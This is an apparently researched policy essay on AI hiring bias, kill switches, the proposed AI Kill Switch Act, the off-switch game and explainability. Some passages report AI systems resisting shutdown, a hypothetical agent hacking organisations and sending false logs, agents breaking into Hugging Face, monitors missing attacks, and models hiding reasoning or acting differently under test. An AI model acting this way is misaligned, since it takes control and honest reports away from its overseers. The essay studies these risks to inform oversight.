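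Workday's defence is a version of the context objection. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, in which Workday says that each customer enables and configures the features, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. It adds that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

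That comparison is weaker than it sounds. Citing a Workday witness, the plaintiffs say employers using Workday's recruiting software received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. Most applications fail with or without AI, so a list of rejections would look much the same either way. Better evidence would compare rejection rates by age, but Workday says the data exchanged in the case does not include age. As in New York, missing information about applicants makes it hard to test for bias.

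The direction of any bias is also hard to guess. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and the plaintiffs argue that this could have revealed his race. Karvonen and Marks used Morehouse as a signal of race in their experiments, and the models they tested favoured candidates connected with it. Workday's tools are different and may not show the same bias.

If Workday wins by arguing that its customers make the decisions, applicants will have to pursue employers one at a time over software that the employers did not build. If the plaintiffs win, liability will extend to Workday because employers handed part of their hiring to it, but the employers will remain subject to the same discrimination laws.

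### Unbiased systems that should not be used

In *Against AI Half Measures*, Hartzog, Richards and colleagues argue that reducing bias deserves attention, money and regulation, but is a half measure on its own. One reason is that the choice among mathematical definitions of fairness is political. They expect that if companies make that choice, many of the definitions will be thin and self-serving.

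Their other reason, which would apply even if everyone agreed on a definition, is that people who work on reducing bias assume the system should exist. A tool that scores applicants' emotions from their faces in video interviews might make equally few mistakes about every race, sex and age group. The employer would still be using people's expressions to decide whether to hire them. Hartzog and colleagues argue that accurate systems are "if anything, more dangerous", because they are more attractive to powerful organisations that might abuse them.

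This criticism applies only to some systems. If the hospital's service gives women worse advice about heart attacks than it gives men, correcting the bias makes the service safer without creating a new means of control. The criticism is strongest when a system's purpose is objectionable, such as covert surveillance of workers, because a more accurate system serves that purpose better.

Hartzog and colleagues would hold developers accountable for their design choices and prohibit the most dangerous designs and deployments. A ban on building emotion-scoring products would stop a firm that sells nothing else, but an employer could still give interview recordings to a general-purpose model that can interpret video and ask which candidates seemed nervous. To prevent that, the ban would have to cover the employer's use as well.

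## Kill switches

Developers build guardrails and bias controls to prevent harm, and kill switches to stop harm that has already begun. Other industries have long used such switches. *AI Kill Switches*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), gives the example of refineries and chemical plants, where automatic systems halt the process when they detect dangerous conditions. But a refinery is in one place with its operator on site, whereas an AI system can run on many computers at once, and the people who notice that something is wrong often can't stop it.

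### What people can switch off

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from the software company Salesforce that lets a customer halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs to continue.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) covers the larger interventions, up to cutting off a building's electricity. The table includes both small and large interventions.

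| What stops | Who can stop it | What else stops | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request, session or agent | The deployer, or the developer if it runs the model | Very little | Nobody notices the harm, or the agent has credentials that nobody knows about |
| An account | The developer | Everything else the customer runs on that account | The user opens another account |
| A model | The developer, for the copies it runs | Every customer's service | Copies are running on other people's computers |
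| A data centre | Its operator | Unrelated services in the building | The operator refuses or nobody can reach it |
| Network connections | Internet and hosting companies | Other traffic on the same routes | One missed route is enough |
| Grid power | The utility, grid operator or government | Everything on the same supply | Backup power keeps the building running |

If the hospital's advice service starts giving dangerous answers, the hospital can take it offline and hardly affect anyone else. The developer can close the hospital's account, which also stops anything else the hospital runs through that account. If the developer shuts down the whole model, the retailer loses its marketing tool and the employer its hiring filter, though nothing was wrong with either. The hospital cannot shut down other customers' services. Goryachev points out on a personal site that a company running agents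 on someone else's model can shut down only its own integration.

Feldgoise and colleagues therefore recommend finding the least disruptive action that would end the incident. Someone has to know where the problem comes from, who controls the relevant switch, how to reach them, and how to check that the shutdown worked.

A kill switch also depends on someone noticing the trouble in time. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI revised its procedures. A monitoring model now reads other models' reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Axios reports that staff must pause the agent unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic has published results from a test of its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten attempts to detect each one. The monitor caught only eight of them every time and missed 20 every time,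 so a kill switch would have been useless against those 20.

### Copies beyond the developer's reach

The developer of an open-weight model cannot switch off the copies that other people have downloaded. If the hospital runs its own copy, only the hospital and the companies that supply its computers, network and power can stop that copy. The same is true of everyone else with a copy. adakonig's blog post *The Wrong Lever* contrasts this with a model on a central server, which has "an owner to call, a login to revoke". Copies are also hard to find. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so Colgan and colleagues expect the places that could run a dangerous system to be smaller, less visible and more numerous than the places that could have produced it.

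A developer can lose control of a model without publishing its weights. In a hypothetical scenario from Colgan and colleagues, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model's weights, fine-tunes it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented computers. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no way to stop the resulting agent. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and sends the firm false logs so that nothing looks wrong.

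A law requiring developers to maintain a kill switch would not help here unless it also barred them from licensing weights on such terms. The firm or the data centre could stop the agent if it knew what was happening. If neither acted, officials would probably need a court order, which takes time. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough. Even if officials did cut it, the data centre might keep running on backup power, as data centres did in two recent events that severed their grid connection. The scenario also assumes that the agent stays where it is. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that cutting the power is unlikely to work against a system that can move elsewhere faster than people can find it.

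In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed stopping downloaded copies through the chips they run on. The chips would work only with a valid authorisation, and withdrawing it would stop whatever was running on them. According to Axios, the think tank says that existing versions of the technology would need hardening against sophisticated attacks, and that countries would have to coordinate to get the mechanism into all cutting-edge AI chips. It would not affect chips already in use without it.

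### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on July 23. It would cover AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The Act would impose duties on a company that runs such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offers it to others through an API or hosted service, if the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It would exempt personal, academic and non-commercial services.

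Because the definition includes products that incorporate a model, a very large deployer could fall under it, but the hospital and the employer would not. According to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the revenue threshold is likely to limit the Act mostly to major AI developers and companies that build systems.

Read literally, that threshold would also exclude a model from the Act in its first year, when people know least about it, because the model earned nothing the year before. The Department of Homeland Security could fix this, since the bill requires the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, to update the definitions within 90 days and every year after that.

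The Act would require the companies it covers to be able to stop a system from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down entirely. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. CISA would have to consider requiring milder steps as well, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving its work to a backup or an earlier version.

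The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of the four main actions after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that one of these incidents had occurred:

- Someone or something interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system did something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people died or the economic damage reached $100 million.
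- The system concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- People lost control of the system, meaning that it pursued a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The action ordered would have to be proportionate to the incident. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order. Fines would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions, including defying an order.

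In October Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, criticised lawmakers' plans for kill switches in general, arguing that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use such a switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Lieu and Moran's bill is clear about who decides, but less so about the rest. It defines an AI system as either the AI itself or software that uses it to operate autonomously, so an order might stop one faulty product or the model behind thousands of them. The test based on the number of deaths is fairly clear, but the test for loss of control is much looser. An agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete could arguably meet it, and the proportionality requirement would then have to prevent an excessive response.

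The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and systems a company has not offered to outsiders. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in that prompted the bill began during a test and involved an unreleased model. A developer that used a dangerous model only internally might have no duty to be able to stop it.

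Supporters reply that the law currently requires even less. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, says in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down when something goes wrong. In response to people who worry mainly about downloaded models, Rep. Ted Lieu said in an August interview posted by his office that advanced closed-weight models were already hacking other companies. Developers still control those models, so requiring them to maintain a switch would make a difference.

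At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic Caucus, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. Otherwise its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### The order of June 12

The US government has already caused a worldwide shutdown without such a law. On the evening of June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone within hours because, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, it could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

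The department had not published its legal basis, but Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought it was probably relying on export controls. These let the department impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before. The rules fit a model's weights best, but a customer who uses an API never receives the weights. Rozenshtein suggested that some dangerous outputs might count as controlled technology. A blog essay in the Harvard Law Review objects that the letter named the models and did not mention individual outputs.

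The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's guardrails that could help someone build a working cyberweapon. He said Anthropic refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and had exposed a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict those other models.

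Rozenshtein's main criticism is that there was no clear standard for how serious a failure of a model's guardrails must be to justify a shutdown, so outsiders could not tell whether the government was responding to a real danger or punishing a company that was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and define a process. Days earlier, Amodei had similarly proposed that the government be able to block dangerous models, but with protection against political favouritism.

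The department lifted the controls on June 30, according to adakonig, and Anthropic restored both models. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, says the order "ended up hurting cyber defenders", who were using the models to find and repair security flaws. The order also covered only one company. Moonshot has since published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable to Mythos 5, and a letter to Moonshot could not switch off the copies.

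Lieu and Moran's bill would set a stated test for the government, allow an appeal and require the government to report to Congress. The June order included none of these. But the bill covers only four kinds of incident, and a tester finding a weakness in a guardrail is not one of them, so it would probably not have authorised the June shutdown. It also would not prevent the Commerce Department from using export controls again.

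### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, analyses when it is worth letting a person stop an AI. In the game, an AI can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to stop it. The AI's goal is the outcome the person wants, but it is uncertain whether the action will achieve it.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. The value of deferring to an overseer then depends on how often the overseer chooses wrongly.

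| Choice | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 | −2 |
| Switch off | | 0 |
| Defer to an overseer who is always right | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | +6 |
| Defer to one who errs 30% of the time | 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 20 | +1.8 |
| Defer to one who errs 50% of the time | 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 20 | −1 |

In general, deferring to an overseer with error rate *e* is worth 6 − 14*e*. Once *e* exceeds 3/7, or about 43%, it is better to switch the system off without asking anyone. An overseer who decides by tossing a coin makes things worse than having no system at all, even if the switch works perfectly, so the value of a switch depends on how well its holder understands the situation.

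If *U* is the value of the action, a perfectly informed overseer allows it when *U* is positive and stops it otherwise. Deferring is then worth the average of max(*U*, 0), which is at least as much as the better of acting and switching off. Any gain comes entirely from the AI's uncertainty about *U*, so an AI that is certain its action is good expects to gain nothing by deferring, even if it is mistaken.

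The result also assumes that the AI shares the person's aims. If it doesn't, it has no reason in the game to accept a shutdown, and a developer has to build a switch that works even when the AI resists. Researchers at Berkeley have already seen seven leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5, try to prevent their own shutdown, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*.

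Different people know enough to use different switches. If the hospital's service suddenly receives hundreds of questions about overdoses, the developer might suspect an attempt to extract dangerous information. The hospital may know that a contaminated batch of medicine has reached its patients, and that this is a very bad time to close the account. If the hospital would misjudge such cases 10% of the time and the developer 45%, deferring to the hospital is worth +4.6 in the example, compared with −0.3 for deferring to the developer.

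The developer is usually the better judge when the evidence is spread across many customers. If an agent behaves oddly once at each of 50 companies, every company may dismiss it as a glitch, while the developer can see the pattern. A government may know things that neither the developer nor its customers know, such as a classified report of an attack. But a minister who must decide within hours will depend on what the companies report, and in June the company and the government disagreed about the most important fact.

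Better information can also make a switch more precise. The June order was meant for foreign nationals, but its effect was global because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. With such a check, it could have obeyed the order and kept serving its American customers, but it would have had to collect more personal information from all its users.

### Stopping a system that others rely on

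The example assumes that switching a system off does no harm. That may be roughly true of a test inside an AI company, where OpenAI's rule of pausing an agent when in doubt makes sense. It is not true of a service that a hospital relies on to sort urgent calls, or of software that helps balance supply and demand on a power grid.

Suppose that switching off causes harm, so that it is worth −5. If nobody can tell whether the action is good, acting is still worth −2, so stopping is no longer the cautious choice. Even with a perfect overseer, the average falls from +6 to 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = +4. Now suppose that the hospital has a backup, such as extra nurses on call, which raises the value of switching off from −5 to −1. Stopping is then once again better than letting the system act unchecked.

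Whether it is right to use a kill switch can depend on the backup, and the developer can provide only part of that backup. The developer can keep an earlier version of the model running, but only the hospital using the model can train nurses to manage without the service or test whether the earlier version works with the hospital's guidelines. TechTarget advises companies to consider shutdown arrangements in their contracts with suppliers before any law requires it.

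The bill partly addresses this problem. CISA would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing its rules. After an order, the company would have to tell operators and users, as far as practicable, how the order might affect them. But the bill does not require advance notice or make hospitals keep a backup. CEPA reports that in June there was no warning or transition period.

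Some supporters of kill switches would prepare for shutdowns by practising them. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* describes the switch as a set of procedures more than a physical button, and proposes regular drills, such as shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that don't take part. A drill would probably reveal which hospitals had no backup, but at some risk to patients. Starting with one hospital at a time, with extra staff on duty, would be safer.

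### The switch as a target

A kill switch that lets an owner stop a system can let an attacker stop it too. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion article, calls the proposed switches backdoors, meaning weaknesses deliberately built into a system. The Clipper Chip was an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with guaranteed access for the government. Officials had vouched for its security, but researchers found a serious flaw the following year. The article warns that AI agents are entering banking, power grids and water systems, so an attacker who took over the switch could disrupt them all at once.

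The comparison is weaker than the article's title suggests. The Clipper Chip gave the government a way to read private messages, whereas under the bill the Secretary sends an order that the company carries out itself. The article acknowledges the difference between exposing messages and taking a service offline. A company that runs its model on its own computers can already cut off its customers, as Anthropic did in June, so requiring it to keep that ability adds little danger. The danger would be greater if CISA's rules required a remote control that officials could operate themselves, or if developers had to build switches into software that runs on a power company's premises.

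The article is more persuasive about foreign customers. A European hospital must consider that Washington might order its supplier to withdraw a model for reasons unrelated to European patients. CyberScoop expects mandatory switches to encourage Europe to rely less on American technology. But the June order had already given European customers reason to worry, and a law with a clear test and an appeal might reassure them more than the present arrangement.

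Companies can make a switch harder to misuse by dividing control over it. A developer might let one employee pause a single agent but require several to approve shutting down a model. It might also check separately that any government order is genuine. Each added approval makes a stolen password less useful to an attacker, but it also delays the shutdown, which matters most when an agent is already spreading through other companies' computers.

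## Explainability

A kill switch is useful only if someone notices in time that a system has gone wrong. Explanations are supposed to help people notice this and challenge mistaken or unlawful decisions. But "explainability" can mean three different things: a model simple enough to read, an explanation that software produces for a single decision after it is made, or research on a network's inner workings. A developer can provide one of these without giving a nurse or a rejected applicant anything they can use.

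### One rejected application

Suppose the employer's hiring filter is a points table. It gives an applicant 4 points for each year of relevant experience, adds 15 for a professional certificate and subtracts 1 for each month out of work in the past five years. Anyone with at least 30 points gets an interview. An applicant with five years' experience, a certificate and nine months out of work scores 20 + 15 − 9 = 26, so the filter rejects the application.

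Anyone can read this model and work out that a gap of five months would have been short enough. The rule may still be unfair, but it is easy to criticise because people can read it. They can see, for example, that it penalises people whose illness kept them out of work, which may be a legal problem. The plaintiffs suing Workday make a similar complaint about its software.

Nobody can read a language model with billions of weights this way. The recruitment firm could use one only to extract dates and certificates from each résumé, and leave the scoring to the points table. A recruiter could then check the extracted facts against the résumé. The firm would lose any other information the language model might have used, relevant or not.

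If the language model scores the résumé itself, the firm has to explain the score afterwards. One method is to change the résumé and run it again. If removing an employment gap raises the score from 26 to 33, software can report that the gap lowered the score by 7 points. Other methods identify the inputs that mattered most, or the training examples that most influenced the result. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* paired advice on drug and fluid doses with mock explanations of these two kinds in a simulated intensive-care unit.

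Explanations that test how a model's output responds to changes in its input can miss factors that affected the output. Suppose a model subtracts 7 points from an applicant's score if the résumé mentions a gap, medical leave or both. When the résumé mentions both, removing either one leaves the score unchanged, so software that tries one change at a time will report that neither mattered.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* replies that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgments either, and people rely on them anyway. That is a good reason to think an imperfect explanation can be useful, but it helps an employer less in a discrimination case, where the court wants to know what actually counted against the applicant.

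Researchers can look for the cause directly in a network's inner workings. They record which parts of the network respond to the words "medical leave", alter those responses and check whether the score changes. Karvonen and Marks similarly adjusted the directions that track race and sex, which an employer using an API could not have done.

An engineer who wants to correct a fault for every customer needs to know what inside the system caused it. A recruiter or nurse who relies on a single output needs to know, often within seconds, whether that output is wrong. A rejected applicant needs to know which facts counted against them, so they can correct a false one or object to one that was used unlawfully. A points table can serve all of these people if it is accurate enough for the job. With a language model, they will probably need different explanations.

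### What individual neurons do

A neuron in a neural network combines numbers from earlier in the network into one number, its activation, which affects later calculations. Anthropic (2023) considered neurons a poor unit to study because many respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. In one image model, the same neuron responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading theory, called superposition, was that a network with too few neurons for its concepts uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore trained a second network to approximate the first while separating its concepts, and studied that network instead.

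*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Cammarata from October 2026, argues that the field misread this evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, which studies the insides of AI models. The essay revisits an early image model whose last layer had almost no neurons that people could easily interpret. With later improvements to the network's design, and no change in its size or training data, at least 99% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

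Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About another 7% have two related functions. Many neurons that appear to mix functions seem to have developed from a single concept. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls all this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one function.

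In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the specialised parts of a related model, and its error in predicting text rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. A second model could use these descriptions to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers accept that some neurons do mix unrelated jobs.

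Researchers elsewhere have reached similar conclusions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons break up a model's work into as few active pieces as the specially trained approximations do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic (Shone through its fellowship programme), looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model pushes it towards the word "John" both when the question is about a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and when it is about the Gospels, the fourth of which is John's. Judged only by what activates it, the neuron would look like an arbitrary mixture. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

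Readable neurons do not necessarily make a decision readable, because a model uses so many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. At the largest model's rate, a 700-token résumé would involve about 200 million neuron activations. Software could summarise them for the applicant, but someone else would have to check that the summary was accurate.

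Explainability research is already useful to engineers. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They also found that most of the methods they tested for making a trained model unlearn hazardous knowledge appear to hide it instead. A developer that learned this before release could choose a better safeguard for every customer.

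These experiments used models with public weights. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that outsiders don't know whether the techniques apply to companies' private designs, but expects at least some of the work to carry over.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what drives the answer. If it were faithful, the recruiter could get an explanation just by reading it. But in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, race and sex never appeared in Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning, even where a different name had changed its decision.

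Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

If a model can solve a hard problem only by writing out the steps, the steps must contain much of the work, which is one reason to trust them. That reason disappears if the model can solve the problem without writing, though this doesn't prove that its written reasoning is misleading. Choosing whom to interview probably never required written steps, since even the 2025 models could give a yes or no without them.

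Developers can look for reasoning that a model leaves out of its written explanation. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues built a tool that identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words at each point, and used it to find internal reasoning that did not appear in the model's output. Such a tool might reveal, for example, that a model was processing an applicant's race while it wrote only about experience.

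An employer can swap the names on a sample of résumés and compare the model's results, which is better evidence of what influences them than the model's own explanation. But this detects only the influences that someone thinks to test.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

An explanation helps a nurse catch errors only if it makes the nurse more likely to reject wrong advice without making them reject too much good advice. A merely persuasive explanation makes the nurse more likely to accept advice whether it is right or wrong.

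Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in a study published in JAMA in 2023. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the experiment. The clinicians read real cases of respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They first diagnosed two cases without AI and were right 73% of the time. They then saw six cases with AI predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

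The researchers randomly assigned about half the clinicians to see explanations as well, in the form of heatmaps that coloured the areas of the X-ray the model had used most. The table shows the change in accuracy from the 73% baseline, in percentage points.

| Model shown to the clinicians | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

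The biased models lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11 points, and the heatmaps recovered only about two of those, a difference that could easily be chance. The margin of error also allows for a benefit of up to seven points, so the experiment does not prove that heatmaps are useless. But the bias was plainly visible, since the heatmaps for the age-biased model highlighted bones, which lose density with age, instead of the lungs. Jabbour pointed out that the clinicians had to understand both the heatmap and what it implied about the model. American regulators had asked developers to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians could review it, and this experiment suggests that such review is a weak safeguard.

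More recent experiments outside hospitals find a similar problem with written explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) had people make a choice, see the AI's suggestion and then decide whether to switch. When participants new to AI read a text explanation, they switched to the AI's answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that may be due to chance. The paper still describes these results as an improvement in "appropriate reliance" because people made the right choice more often overall.

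Whether that improvement is worth having depends on the system and its use. Let *a* be the share of the AI's advice that is correct. If both differences are real, explanations change the share of right choices by

4.7*a* − 2.3(1 − *a*) percentage points.

If the AI is right 90% of the time, this is a gain of 4 points. The gain disappears if the AI is right less than about a third of the time. With a 90% accurate AI, it also disappears if accepting a wrong answer does more than about 18 times as much damage as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true for a drug dose, but probably not for a marketing email.

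Some medical studies are more encouraging. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites an experiment in which heatmaps made radiologists working with AI 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions, possibly because a lesion is in a particular place and a radiologist can check the highlighted spot. The paper acknowledges that explanations may not reliably reveal when a model is relying on an irrelevant pattern, as Jabbour's biased models did.

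*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a test with 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and heatmaps raised it only to 88.5%, a gain that was not statistically significant. In another study, 118 participants preferred counterfactual explanations, which show how the input would have to differ to change the result. They reported better understanding and more trust and satisfaction. But they were not clinicians, and someone can trust an explanation more without getting better at spotting mistakes.

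*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, describes a study that deliberately gave clinicians a mix of right and wrong advice. Explanations made them better overall at accepting the right advice and rejecting the wrong. The review also found that over-reliance and similar biases sometimes appeared when explanations were very reassuring or staff were short of time. A developer can make explanations less reassuring, but the hospital decides how much time staff have for each patient.

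Heatmaps may be more useful to an engineer than to a clinician, because the engineer can compare hundreds of them without the pressure of a waiting patient and notice that the heatmaps repeatedly highlight bones. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* distinguishes between using explanations to find faults during development and using them to help clinicians with individual decisions. It also cites researchers who would rather test medical models thoroughly than depend on explanations.

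### The right to an explanation

European law gives some people a right to an explanation of decisions about them. The main ruling came after an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by another firm, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, by failing to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved". A second Austrian court, asked to enforce that decision, wanted to know what the firm had to provide.

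In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 that a firm using automated credit assessment must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, connects this to the customer's right to challenge the decision, which depends on understanding it.

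By this standard, the formula behind the points table would not be an adequate explanation on its own, even though the model is simple enough to read. A list of neurons would be worse. Telling an applicant that a nine-month gap had lowered their score by nine points, and that five months would have been short enough, would come much closer. But a fluent explanation that left out the real reason would not describe the principles actually applied, so the firm still needs a way to find out what affected the score.

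Dun & Bradstreet could not refuse to explain its methods simply by calling them a trade secret. A firm that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the firm's interests against the customer's. The Court also ruled out national laws that deny access, as a general rule, whenever a trade secret is at stake.

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer. Under *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a person can ask for one when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies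 only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Employment is one of the areas covered, so the rejected applicant could ask the employer for an explanation.

BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues for a broad reading of Article 86. BEUC, a European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, says explanations should enable people to recognise violations of their rights and should include the system's purpose and the specific data used. The article's wording is less detailed.

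It is unclear how much people can use Article 86 yet. Most of the AI Act has applied since August 2026, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows that the rules for classifying these high-risk systems, and the main duties attached to them, will not apply until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems.

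Both rights arise from a decision about a person. A developer could publish a full technical account of its model without explaining why a particular applicant was not offered an interview. The duty to explain can fall on an organisation other than the one that makes the final decision, as in the Austrian case, where it fell on the firm that had calculated the score. But that firm had used the customer's own data to assess the customer, whereas a company that had only trained a general-purpose model would not have known that the customer existed.

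### What a developer can prepare in advance

The need to understand how a model works is a good reason to put duties on its developers. They have the weights and activations, they can afford the research, and one discovery can improve every later use. A legislature could also require them to supply tools that let customers test how changing an input affects the output, since few hospitals or employers could build such tools themselves.

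The developer can't decide alone whether an explanation is adequate. In *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) ask what an explanation must enable a clinician, a patient or a healthcare organisation to do. A nurse using a hospital's advice service may need a warning that the answer rests on an outdated guideline. The patient may need to know which symptom led to the advice, in case the service misunderstood it. The only way to find out whether either explanation works is to test it with nurses and patients under the usual time pressure, with some wrong answers included.

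Even a perfect tool may lack information needed to explain a decision. Suppose it correctly reports that a five-month gap would have raised the applicant's score from 26 to 30. If the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 30, the applicant would have got an interview with that gap. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 of 500 applicants, a score of 30 might not have been enough, and someone would have to compare it with the other applicants' scores to find out.

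## Whether tests before release predict what happens in use

Developers test a model before hospitals use it on patients or employers use it on applicants. Governing development alone can work only if those tests predict fairly well what happens in use. Nobody can test a model in every context where harm must stay tolerable, so developers test in some and infer the rest. The inference can fail because the users or setting differ from those in the tests, because someone makes the model more capable after release, or because the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

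### The same answer for different people

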